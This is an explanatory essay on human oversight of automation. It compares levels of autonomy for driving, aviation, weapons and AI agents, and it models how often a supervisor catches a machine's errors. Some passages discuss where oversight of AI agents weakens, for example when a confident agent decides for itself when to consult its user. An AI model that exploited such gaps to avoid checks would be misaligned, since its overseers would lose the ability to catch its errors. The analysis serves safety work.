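# Where human oversight fails as AI moves from perceiving to recommending to deciding

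## Stages of automation and what oversight requires

Human oversight of automation means keeping a person in a position to correct a machine. That person must be able to notice that the machine is wrong and change the outcome in time. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently performing a function that a human formerly carried out. Such functions range from sounding an alarm to administering a drug, and the person's share of the work varies with the function.

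A single hospital ward can contain every stage of automation. A bedside monitor tracks a patient's heart rate and blood pressure and sounds an alert when the pressure drops. A diagnostic program combines that reading with the patient's temperature and blood tests and lists a bloodstream infection as a probable cause. A treatment program recommends a drug and dose to raise the blood pressure. An infusion pump then delivers the drug into a vein and adjusts the flow as the pressure changes.

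Suppose the patient is bleeding internally. With only the monitor, the doctor gets a correct alert and has to find the cause unaided. With the diagnostic program, the doctor has to doubt a plausible but wrong diagnosis and go back to the evidence. With the treatment program, the screen shows a drug and a dose, and the doctor has to trace them back to the mistaken diagnosis. Once the pump runs by itself, someone has to notice the mistake while the drug is already flowing, and the pump may be keeping the patient's blood pressure looking normal.

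### The four stages

The four machines on the ward match the four stages of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) set out in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. The stages follow the order in which people process information. In information acquisition, the machine senses, filters or highlights data, as the monitor does. In information analysis, it combines data into an assessment, such as a diagnosis. In decision selection, it picks a course of action, and in action implementation, it carries it out.

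Parasuraman and colleagues proposed the model as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They thought the choice mattered because automation replaces some of people's work and changes the work they still do. A doctor with a diagnostic program still diagnoses, but now does so by checking the program's answer.

Designers can automate one stage heavily and leave the others to people. A hospital may let software make the diagnosis and leave the choice of treatment to the doctor, or it may have the doctor make the diagnosis and enter it into a system that selects the drug. In practice, though, systems that automate a late stage usually automate the earlier ones too, because a machine that chooses a treatment needs some assessment of the patient to work from.

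### The ten levels

The stages describe which part of a task a machine performs. How much of that part it performs is a separate matter, and an older scale deals with it. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) drew up the scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of how people operate the arms and sensors of underwater vehicles from a distance. Designers had traditionally treated automation as binary, with each task going either to the human or to the machine, as *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) recounts. The 1978 scale put eight steps between the two extremes. The original table ran to three pages, and later writers usually reprint a condensed version along these lines:

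| Level | What the machine does | What remains for the human | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help with the choice | Find the options, choose, act | Manual, or perceiving if the machine supplies information |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Choose and act | Recommending |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choose and act | Recommending |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Accept or reject it, and act | Recommending |
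| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | Approve or refuse | Deciding, with approval |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the human vetoes it within a set time | Veto in time | Deciding, with supervision |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | Follow the reports and step in | Deciding, with supervision |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human on request | Ask | Deciding, with little human part |
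| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only when its own rules call for it | Respond to what arrives | Deciding, with little human part |
| 10 | Acts without reference to the human | Nothing | Deciding, with no human part |

The last column groups the levels into perceiving, recommending and deciding. A machine is perceiving when it carries out only the first two stages and a person chooses what to do. It is recommending when it proposes a course of action and a person makes the choice. It is deciding when it selects the action itself, whether a person must approve the action, can stop it, or has no part in it. Levels 4 and 5 are close. A doctor who reads a recommended dose and orders it may do nearly the same thing physically as one who presses "approve" so that the pump delivers it. The levels differ in whose choice it is by default and in how much the person must do before anything happens.

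The ten levels mainly describe decision selection and what follows it, but the idea of a level applies to every stage. In information acquisition, for example, a monitor that shows one abnormal reading and hides the other nineteen has a much higher level of automation than one that shows all twenty and highlights the abnormal one. A single number therefore cannot describe a system. To compare systems, researchers often combine stage and level into a ranking called the degree of automation, in which later stages and higher levels both count as more. The ranking has no fixed distance between its steps, and some systems cannot be ranked against each other. For example, there is no agreed way to decide whether the monitor that hides nineteen readings, which works at an early stage and a high level, is more automated than a program that lists every possible treatment, which works at a late stage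 and a low level.

### Oversight as a product of three probabilities

For a person to stop a machine's error, three things have to happen in order. The person has to examine the output. Having examined it, the person has to recognise the error. Having recognised it, the person has to intervene successfully before the harm occurs. The catch rate, meaning the share of a machine's dangerous errors that the human stops, is then

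catch rate = P(the human examines the output) × P(the error is recognised, given examination) × P(intervention succeeds in time, given recognition)

If a nurse examines 90 per cent of the pump's dangerous settings, recognises 70 per cent of those as wrong, and corrects 95 per cent of the ones recognised, the catch rate is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.95, or about 0.60. Out of 1,000 dangerous settings, the nurse examines 900, recognises 630 as wrong and corrects about 599. About 400 reach a patient, even though none of the three rates looks alarming on its own.

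The product cannot exceed its smallest factor. In the example, a flawless stop button would raise the catch rate only from 0.60 to 0.63, because recognition, the smallest factor, would still be 0.7. Raising recognition to 0.9 instead would bring the catch rate to 0.77. If the nurse grew used to a reliable pump and examined only 30 per cent of its dangerous settings, the catch rate would drop to 0.20, even though the nurse's skill and the stop button were unchanged.

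The multiplication is ordinary probability, but the division into three steps is a convention, not an established law of human behaviour. It leaves out lucky catches, such as when a nurse stops the pump for an unrelated reason. It is used below to identify which factor falls when oversight fails. The factors also affect one another. Requiring nurses to sign off every setting may raise examination towards 1 but lower recognition, because they look at each setting for less time.

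The catch rate alone does not measure safety. If a pump makes a dangerous error in one setting per 1,000 and the nurse catches 60 per cent of them, about 40 errors per 100,000 settings get through. If a better pump errs once in 10,000 settings and the nurse catches only 20 per cent, about 8 get through. The better pump is safer even though the oversight is far worse, but patients now depend almost entirely on its error rate staying as low as its makers measured. The catch rate also leaves out cases in which a person overrules a machine that was right.

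### Why people make poor monitors

The worry that automation weakens the people who oversee it predates modern AI, and much of the later discussion goes back to a short paper on industrial plants and flight decks, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). It starts from a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and tries to remove him, but still leaves him the tasks nobody could work out how to automate. Those tasks are essentially to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes both harder. Her reasons fit fairly neatly under the three factors of the catch rate, although she did not arrange them that way.

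Examination suffers because attention does not last. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance, going back to 1950, which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The usual answer is an alarm, but then someone must notice when the alarm fails. Compulsory logs do not solve the problem either, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

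Operators may struggle to recognize a fault because they have no standard to judge by. If engineers installed a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, no person can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task" where human judgement was inadequate in the first place. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the problem can no longer be controlled. For example, a pump that holds a bleeding patient's blood pressure steady would hide the blood loss.

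Operators who only monitor get worse at intervening because their skills and knowledge fade. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. After years of monitoring, a formerly experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one, and has to take over just when the process is behaving oddly. Operators also need time to learn the current state of the process. Bainbridge observed that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over at once can't do this and acts on minimum information.

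Bainbridge suggested several ways to reduce these problems. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system can shut itself down. Where a fault develops over several minutes, a person has time to work out what is happening. For failures within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. She also suggested short periods of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator practice. The most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may in her view need the most spending on operator training. She based her argument on earlier studies and on practice, and reported no catch rates. She gave good reasons to expect each factor to fall, but did not show by how much, or at which stage of automation the fall begins.

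### Four terms for what goes wrong

Later researchers gave names to the conditions Bainbridge described, and the names overlap.

Automation complacency is a failure to check a machine often enough, typically because it has worked well so far. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, reports that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Complacency is therefore partly a result of workload, and "laziness" is a poor description of it.

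Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong output or to miss a problem it did not flag. A doctor who gives the recommended drug despite signs of bleeding makes an error of commission. A nurse who overlooks a patient's falling blood pressure because no alarm sounded makes an error of omission. Researchers have usually studied automation bias and complacency separately, but errors of omission show how closely related they are. Bias can make people less likely to examine the evidence, and it can also make them less likely to recognize a problem when they do examine it, because they defer to the machine.

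Situation awareness is a person's current knowledge of the state of the task and the machine, and of what will happen next. A pilot may know the aircraft's altitude but be mistaken about what the autopilot is set to do. Training slides from the consultancy SA Technologies list the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 at Strasbourg as a possible example, in which the crew set the autopilot to descend at 3,300 feet per minute instead of at an angle of 3.3 degrees. Poor situation awareness makes people less likely to recognize a problem and slower to intervene.

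The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of awareness and readiness that follows when a machine takes over a task a person used to control. *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) traces the phrase to a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control and reports that even specialists disagreed about what the loop was. Some writers meant the loss of physical control, and others meant the loss of attention. The paper proposes separating the two. A driver who steers and watches the road is in the loop, one who watches while the car steers is on the loop, and one who has stopped watching is out of the loop. Under these definitions, a supervisor who hands over physical control can still provide oversight by staying on the loop.

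### Oversight and control

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes oversight from control, terms that writers on AI policy often use interchangeably. In the paper's usage, control is operational. It acts before or during the machine's operation and aims to prevent failures. Oversight is part of management and policy, or takes place after the event, and often works by detecting and correcting failures. A dose limit built into an infusion pump is control, and it works with nobody in the room. A nurse who sees that a dose within the limit is wrong for the patient is exercising oversight, but needs some means of control, even if only a stop button, to intervene.

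Oversight in the catch-rate sense is closest to what Manheim and Homewood call active oversight, in which a person follows the system in real time. They argue that this is possible only when the person understands the system and its outputs, can detect failures, and can intervene before the harm appears. Some systems act too fast for a person to intervene, and their example is the electronics that meter fuel into a car engine. Other systems are too hard to understand, so a person with plenty of time to read a language model's change to a large program may still be unable to tell what it will do. In their view, a person who only approves such output gives an essentially automatic process a veneer of oversight.

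### Where control degrades, and whether evidence transfers

Bainbridge's reasons apply most clearly when a machine acts while a person watches. They apply less clearly when the machine only sorts information, because the person still has to decide something and so has a reason to examine the information. Some researchers hold that human performance deteriorates sharply between these two cases, when the machine goes from analysing information to choosing what to do. The evidence from driving, aviation, weapons and AI agents bears on two questions, one of which is whether this happens or whether people lose control gradually or at some other point, though each field defines its own levels of autonomy.

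Safety evidence gathered at one stage may not hold at the next. A hospital might test its diagnostic program with doctors who read each diagnosis before choosing a treatment, and find that the doctors catch most of the program's mistakes. If the hospital later connects the program to the treatment software and the pump, the program is as accurate as before, but the system now runs under two conditions that the trial didn't include. Treatment can begin without anyone reading the diagnosis. The system is also a closed loop, meaning that its actions change its later inputs. The drug alters the patient's blood pressure, which the program then takes as its next reading.

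## How driving, aviation, weapons and AI-agent schemes divide autonomy

Engineers, regulators and armed forces rarely use the four stages or the ten levels directly. Each field has its own scale of autonomy, usually with five or six steps, and the same number can mean very different things. A Level 3 car drives itself until it asks the person in the driver's seat to take over. On one scale for weapons, Level 3 means a program picks a target and waits for a person to approve the attack. On one scale for AI agents, a Level 3 user can comment on the agent's work and pause it, but may be unable to take it over. Anyone comparing evidence across these fields needs to know what each scale ranks and which boundary its makers cared about most.

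### Driving

Most writing about automated cars uses six levels that SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers, first issued in 2014 as J3016. The April 2021 edition is titled *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The levels depend on who does what in the "dynamic driving task", which includes moment-to-moment steering, braking and accelerating, and watching the road and responding to it, but not choosing the destination. Someone or something must also serve as the fallback, which takes over when the system fails or meets conditions outside its design.

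| Level | Name | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Human | Human | Human |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | System does one, human the other | Human | Human |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | System | Human | Human |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | System, in set conditions | System | Human, on request |
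| 4 | High Driving Automation | System, in set conditions | System | System |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | System, wherever a human could drive | System | System |

The largest change comes between Levels 2 and 3. A person using a Level 2 system may go miles without steering or using the pedals, but is still the driver and has to watch the road. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the entire driving task while it is on, and SAE International reserves the term "automated driving system" for these levels. A Level 3 user doesn't have to watch the road, but has to stay ready to take over. In the standard's example, the user takes over when a fault occurs or the car leaves its permitted conditions. If the user fails to do so, the car does something like stopping in its lane. At Level 4, the car has to bring itself to a stable, low-risk state without help, even after a complete loss of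 power.

Even Level 1 covers all four stages, though only for a narrow part of driving. Adaptive cruise control, for example, senses the car ahead, estimates the gap, chooses a speed and applies the brakes. Higher levels automate more of the driving, and eventually the person no longer has to watch. Every level above 0 is therefore a form of deciding rather than recommending.

SAE's committee deliberately left out warnings and advice, reasoning that a blind-spot alarm neither performs part of the driving task nor changes the driver's role. It also left out automatic emergency braking, which acts without the driver's approval, because it intervenes only for a moment. A car that brakes by itself for a pedestrian can therefore be Level 0. J3016 also has no separate level for cars that propose a lane change and wait for the driver to confirm it. Research organised by these levels can show a good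 deal about people who watch a machine act, but the levels don't distinguish analysis from recommendation.

### Aviation

The aviation scheme is the closest to the four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues because it is based on them. In March 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of a concept paper on machine learning in aviation. The agency added a second variable to the stages, the user's authority, meaning the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. The sub-levels below come from that paper, and Level 0 from EASA's more recent wording.

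| Level | Name | What the system does | User's authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Non-decisional information automation | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | No direct user |
| 1A | Human augmentation | Supports information acquisition and analysis | Full |
| 1B | Human assistance | Supports decision-making | Full |
| 2A | Human-AI cooperation | Acts automatically on decisions the user directs | Full |
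| 2B | Human-AI collaboration | Decides and acts under the user's supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Safeguarded advanced automation | Decides and acts, and the user can override when necessary | Limited, upon alerting |
| 3B | Non-supervised advanced automation | Decides and acts with no user involved | Not applicable |

EASA's Level 1A covers anything that improves the information a person sees, from sorting it to predicting what comes next. Level 1B begins when the system helps with a choice among options. Even a system that suggests a radio frequency for the pilot to confirm or change is at Level 1B. Some researchers expect human performance to decline when automation moves from analysing information to choosing what to do, which is where EASA separates the two levels. On paper, however, the user keeps full authority at both.

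At Level 2A the machine begins to act. When an aircraft coming in to land reaches its "decision height", where the crew must either continue or climb away, a 2A system may decide to continue, but the pilot can still overrule it. Level 2A also includes cases in which the pilot decides and the system carries out the decision, such as setting up the aircraft for its approach. Approval therefore seems to belong at 2A, but the boundary is unclear because EASA also notes that a Level 1 system may carry out actions automatically without affecting its level. An applicant who is unsure which level applies must assume the higher one.

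The agency's example of 2B is a virtual co-pilot that shares tasks with a human pilot, converses in ordinary language and helps reassign the work during the flight. At 3A, one operator oversees a fleet of drones and ends a single drone's flight after an alert. The boundary between 2B and 3A matters most. At Level 2 a person must be able to intervene in every decision or action, whereas at 3A the person can override the system only when safety requires it. In 2024 the agency considered that Levels 1 and 2 left existing accountability unchanged, but that Level 3 would need separate thought about who is accountable for what.

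Later texts keep this structure. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07) in response to the European Union's AI Act. *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, a report in the trade outlet Unmanned Airspace, described them as preparation for future requirements at Levels 1 and 2. In June 2026 EASA released a draft third issue of the concept paper for comment. The draft adds Level 3, where the human user may be remote or absent, according to EASA's announcement (2026). *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September, lists four broad levels, including Level 0, which is missing from the 2024 table. Level 1 now starts where a person first deals directly with the system.

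The aviation scheme covers only systems that contain AI. Under the 2024 rules, a conventional autopilot that flies the aircraft for hours gets no level, while a machine-learning program that suggests a radio frequency gets level 1B. Each system has one fixed level, the highest it can reach, whereas a car's level depends on which feature is on at the time.

### Weapons

The usual reference in weapons policy is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. Its categories depend on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, engages only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. It may do almost everything else by itself, including searching for and tracking potential targets, pointing them out to the operator, timing the shot and homing in. An autonomous weapon, once activated,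 can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon designed to let the operator stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

A missile is semi-autonomous if an officer fires it at a particular ship and it then follows and hits that ship without anyone steering it. It automates every stage except decision selection, which a person does. The stages are useful here because such a weapon would be hard to place on a single scale from manual to automatic. A gun that protects a warship by shooting down whatever missiles its radar detects is autonomous, even if a sailor is ready to switch it off.

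The definition of a supervised weapon also includes a time condition, which other schemes mostly lack. The operator must be able to stop the weapon before it does unacceptable damage. This condition corresponds to the third factor of the catch rate, successful intervention before the harm.

A weapon's category determines how much scrutiny it gets. Some autonomous weapons need an additional review by senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, and the 2023 revision clarified which ones (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are some supervised ones, such as those that defend a crewed ship or base against a sudden attack.

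The directive bans no type of autonomous weapon, and an article in War on the Rocks set out to correct the common belief that it does. Its central requirement is that both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to allow commanders and operators, in the Department of Defense's words, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The article objects to the phrase "human in the loop" because it implies continuous oversight during an attack, which even conventional weapons do not have. On this reading, the required judgement can come before launch, when a commander authorises the use of force. That is closer to control than to oversight, as Manheim and Homewood use the terms. It can limit where and when a weapon operates, but it leaves nobody in a position to notice an error that appears after launch.

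The directive classifies weapons, so it has no category for separate software that sifts intelligence and draws up target lists. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that treating the whole "kill chain" as a weapon system would require a new definition.

A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* said that people "routinely conflated" terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". The deadline passed in early September, so new definitions may already exist or may come soon.

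Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist and campaigner against autonomous weapons, proposed a scale with finer steps in *Staying in the Loop* (2016):

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program provides a list of targets, and a person chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects a target, and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects a target, and a person has a limited time to veto it.
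5. A program selects a target and starts the attack without human involvement.

The list looks like a shortened version of Sheridan and Verplank's, but Sharkey used it to judge weapons as well as to describe them. His standard was Level 1, where the person must know the situation at the target, have time to consider whether the attack is necessary and appropriate, and be able to call it off quickly. He thought Level 2 could be acceptable if the person really deliberated, though he worried that people would take the top entry of a ranked list. He rejected Level 3 because of automation bias, and he also rejected Levels 4 and 5.

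The two schemes lead to opposite conclusions about the same weapon. If a program proposes one target and fires once an operator approves, the operator has arguably selected the target, so the weapon is semi-autonomous under the directive and needs no additional review. Sharkey considered that arrangement already unacceptable. Part of the disagreement is moral, and part is about how often a person who approves a machine's choice would notice that it was wrong. Evidence about targeting in practice might settle the factual part, which the definitions cannot.

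### AI agents

AI agents, which are programs that use tools such as a web browser or a code editor to carry out multi-step tasks, have no agreed scale of autonomy yet. One proposal, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), ranks agents by the role their user plays. It illustrates every level with the same imagined agent, using the same model, tools and research request about the use of generative AI in the United States.

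At Level 1 the user is an operator, who plans and does the research while the agent suggests search terms, summarises reports on request and completes lines of code. At Level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it, keeps some of the tasks and can take over at any moment, for instance if the agent invents references. At Level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent leads the work for long stretches and asks for preferences and expert advice. The user can pause it and request changes, but may be unable to edit its output or take control directly. At Level 4 the user is an approver. The agent involves the user only when it is stuck or needs permission for a consequential action. At Level 5 the user is an observer, who can watch the agent and use an emergency stop.

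Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is chosen by its developer, not determined by its capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before each step, or let a weak one run unattended on simple tasks. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it may have high autonomy if it runs calculations all day with nobody watching.

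The essay doesn't single out any boundary between levels as decisive, but oversight changes considerably at Level 3, where the user becomes a consultant. Operators and collaborators look at the work because they are doing part of it, while a consultant looks mainly when the agent asks. Examination, the first factor of the catch rate, then depends partly on the agent's judgement of when to ask, and an agent that is wrong but confident may not ask. The essay lists the timing of consultation among its open problems.

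The essay's levels are also hard to read as a measure of human oversight because a "user" can be a person or another AI. A medical agent that consults its user at every turn counts as having low autonomy even if the user is a chatbot and no human sees the exchange.

The second proposal comes from computer security. Reavis (2026), in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, proposed six levels for discussion among the members of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that Reavis heads. The levels deliberately echo the ones for cars, but they rank what a machine needs permission for:

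- Level 0: the AI provides information, analysis or recommendations, and people perform every action.
- Level 1: the AI acts, but a person approves each action first.
- Level 2: a person approves a plan or a batch, and the AI carries out the steps.
- Level 3: the AI decides and acts within set boundaries, such as expenses up to $1,000, and refers anything beyond them to a person.
- Level 4: the AI acts across a broad area while people watch for anomalies and step in.
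- Level 5: the AI sets goals and may change its own behaviour, under strategic oversight only.

Reavis sees "a fundamental shift" at Level 3, where people stop approving actions or plans and define limits instead. The limits must be technical, because a policy that an agent may change only test systems means little if the agent has access to the live ones. Reavis considers Level 5 unsuitable for any business today.

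Level 0 bears most directly on whether human control weakens between analysis and choice, because Reavis puts the two together and calls the risk "minimal because the AI has no action capability". This makes sense to a security specialist, since a program that cannot act cannot delete a database. But on a hospital ward, Level 0 includes both a program that displays blood pressure and one that recommends the wrong drug for a bleeding patient. If the doctor follows the recommendation, the patient gets the same wrong drug that an automatic pump would have delivered. The risk is minimal only if people reliably reject bad advice, and assigning a program to Level 0 does not test whether they do. Reavis does say that controls at Level 0 should focus on output quality, and that autonomy alone does not determine risk.

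The two proposals also differ on where they place human approval. Reavis puts it at Level 1, near the bottom of the scale, because a person approves every action, while Feng and colleagues put it at Level 4, near the top, because a person approves only exceptional ones. A company that reports "human approval" for its agent could mean either arrangement.

### The schemes side by side

Any table that aligns these scales is approximate. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on robots, sets the driving levels beside two robot scales and warns that they are "not directly equivalent". The table below splits deciding into more categories than before, because several schemes distinguish a person who is watching from one who is only on call.

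| | Driving: SAE International | Aviation: EASA | Weapons: Directive 3000.09 | Weapons: Sharkey | AI agents: Feng and colleagues | AI agents: Reavis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it ranks | Roles in the driving task | The user's authority | Who selects the target | Human deliberation over each attack | The user's involvement | What needs permission |
| Perceiving | No level | 0, 1A | Semi-autonomous, if part of a weapon | 1 | 1 | 0 |
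| Recommending | No level | 1B | Semi-autonomous, if part of a weapon | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Deciding, with approval | No level | 2A | Semi-autonomous | 3 | 1 for actions, 2 and 3 for plans | 1, 2 |
| Deciding, person watching | 1, 2 | 2A, 2B | Operator-supervised | 4 | 2, 3 | 4 |
| Deciding, person on call | 3 | 3A | No category | No level | 4 | 3 |
| Deciding, little or no human part | 4, 5 | 3B | Autonomous, unsupervised | 5 | 5 | 5 |
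| Main boundary | 2 to 3 | 2B to 3A | Semi-autonomous to autonomous | 2 to 3 | None named; direct takeover may end at 3 | 2 to 3 |
| What it leaves out | Warnings, advice, emergency braking | Conventional automation; changes of mode in flight | Separate software that proposes targets | How the machine gathers and analyses information | Whether the user is human; how much harm the agent could do | Any difference between showing and advising |

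The driving and aviation schemes put their main boundary where the person stops following the machine continuously. The directive and Reavis's proposal put it where the machine no longer needs a person to choose or approve its next action. Sharkey puts it earlier than any of these, between choosing from a list and approving a single proposal. No scheme puts it between perceiving and recommending. EASA and Sharkey mark that step, but neither treats it as the point where human control is lost.

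Agreement among the schemes is weak evidence about where people begin to fail. The schemes mostly sort duties and permissions, and actions are easier to regulate than influence. A regulator can tell from a design document whether software can move an aircraft's controls, but needs an experiment to find out whether a suggestion has swayed a pilot. The schemes could therefore agree and still miss a drop in performance at the step from analysis to recommendation.

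### Criticism of levels

People tend to read numbered levels as stages, with the highest as the goal. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), which rates AI systems on several dimensions, warns that its levels are "not stages of progression" and that a higher one is not inherently better. In aviation, the levels are partly stages. EASA based its three levels on industry forecasts and related them to a plan that most companies shared, which was to start with assistance, move on to teaming and finally seek more autonomy.

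Numbering the levels also makes uneven steps look even. In a car, the driver must watch the road at both Level 1 and Level 2. At Level 3, the driver no longer has to watch the road but must be ready to take over at short notice. The level numbers don't show that this duty is new, or that Level 3 might be harder for a human than Levels 2 and 4. Testing whether it is harder requires evidence from outside the taxonomy, such as crash records and takeover experiments.

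A second complaint is that these schemes give a whole system a single level. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* that levels of autonomy were of little help to designers. The board thought the levels focused attention on the computer rather than its collaboration with people, and wrongly implied that a vehicle would operate at one level for a whole mission. Under EASA's rule, a system takes the highest level it meets, so the label can leave out its lower-level functions. A landing system that suggests radio frequencies and also decides by itself whether to continue an approach would be labeled 2A. A reader of that label would learn nothing about the suggestions, which may be where the pilot's attention lapses. J3016 avoids part of this problem by rating the feature in use rather than the car. Reavis likewise asked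 whether an AI agent that needs Level 3 for some actions and Level 1 for others should have a single level at all. Reavis also suggested that an agent might drop from Level 3 to Level 1 when something looks wrong.

The most serious objection for oversight is that a level describes a system's design, not what people do with it. SAE International's J3016 defines a "role" as what the design expects of a person, "not necessarily" what the person does, so a driver who neglects the road while using adaptive cruise control "still has the role of driver". The aviation levels likewise depend on what the user is able to monitor and override, and the directive's supervised category depends on what the design lets an operator do.

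Suppose two equally skilled drivers use the same Level 2 system, but one is watching the road when 90 per cent of its dangerous errors occur and the other for only 30 per cent. The first driver's catch rate is three times the second's. The level doesn't capture this difference, so a safety case that cites "Level 2, with a human supervising" shows only what kind of driver the designers hoped for.

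### Levels as a way to allocate responsibility

Defenders can reply that the levels were meant to define roles, not measure behaviour. SAE International lists their first purpose as clarifying the human driver's role, if there is one, and their second as settling questions of scope for laws, regulations and standards. For those purposes, the gap between role and conduct is an advantage. If a car's level depended on whether the driver was paying attention, a driver could shed responsibility by looking at a phone. Because the role stays fixed, a court or an insurer can say that the driver had a duty and neglected it.

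The other schemes allocate responsibility too. The directive's categories determine which weapons go to senior officials for review. Reavis would let a business owner authorise a Level 1 agent but require an executive to approve a Level 4 one, with reviews as often as every week. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates so that other developers know how autonomously an agent behaves. The definition of "fully autonomous" can also determine what a contract forbids. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic in early 2026 after the company rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance.

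Reavis says the driving levels provide a vocabulary that regulators, manufacturers, insurers and consumers all understand. This is somewhat optimistic. Shared terms help only if people agree on what they mean, and the engineers who maintain J3016 said in 2021 that the new edition addressed "frequently misunderstood concepts".

The defence is sound but incomplete, because a duty only helps safety if a person can perform it. Bainbridge's operators were clearly responsible for monitoring, but she argued that nobody could do it for long. If a scheme makes someone answerable for an impossible task, investigators will know whom to blame after an accident, but the accident will be no less likely. EASA now similarly tells aviation authorities that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that they should ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal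 operations.

A scheme can also rank systems by the evidence for trusting them instead of by their autonomy. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes six levels, T0 to T5, for how well developers have justified trust in a robot. At T1, they have justified trust only for narrow, largely predefined behaviour, with independent limits on speed, force and workspace. At T5, they maintain a process for checking whether the evidence still justifies the robot's current authority. A robot that acts entirely alone could be at T0 if nobody has substantiated any claim about it.

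## When the machine only perceives

A machine that only shows what is there and leaves every action to a person can still carry significant risk. Two of the best-documented failures of human oversight, both in air defence, began with a wrong picture of what was in the sky.

### From raw data to a picture

An air-defence radar receives echoes from aircraft, weather and waves. Software joins successive echoes into a "track", a record of a moving object's position, speed and altitude. It then removes tracks that look like clutter. It queries the others by radio using a system called identification friend or foe (IFF), and a friendly aircraft should reply with a code. It then labels each track as, for example, friend, unknown or hostile, and may sort the hostile ones by urgency. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) lists these functions for two American systems,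 the Navy's AEGIS and the Army's Patriot. Operators can label tracks by hand or let the software do it.

Errors in filtering and errors in labelling are hard to catch for different reasons. If the software drops a dangerous track as clutter, the operator never sees it and cannot question it, however alert they are. Someone could audit the discarded tracks later, but this is slow because dangerous tracks are rare. If a filter discards 10,000 tracks and ten were dangerous, an auditor who reviews 100 at random has less than a one-in-ten chance of finding any of the ten.

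A wrong label at least stays visible, but a person needs evidence from another source to recognise that it is wrong. A doctor can check a diagnostic program's result by examining the patient, while a radar operator who doubts the label "missile" may have only the radar that produced it.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Even an accurate detector's alarms are usually false when the thing it detects is rare. Suppose a hospital program screens 10,000 patients for a bloodstream infection that 1 per cent of them have. It flags 95 per cent of the patients who have the infection (its sensitivity) and 5 per cent of those who don't.

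| | Infected | Not infected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| No alarm | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms are real, or about 16 per cent. In general, if *p* is the prevalence, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-alarm rate,

share of alarms that are real = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Perfect sensitivity would raise the share of alarms that are real only to 17 per cent, because it would not reduce the false alarms from the 9,900 healthy patients. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent would raise the share to 49 per cent. The share also depends on where the hospital uses the program. On a ward where 10 per cent of patients have the infection, 68 per cent of the same program's alarms would be real.

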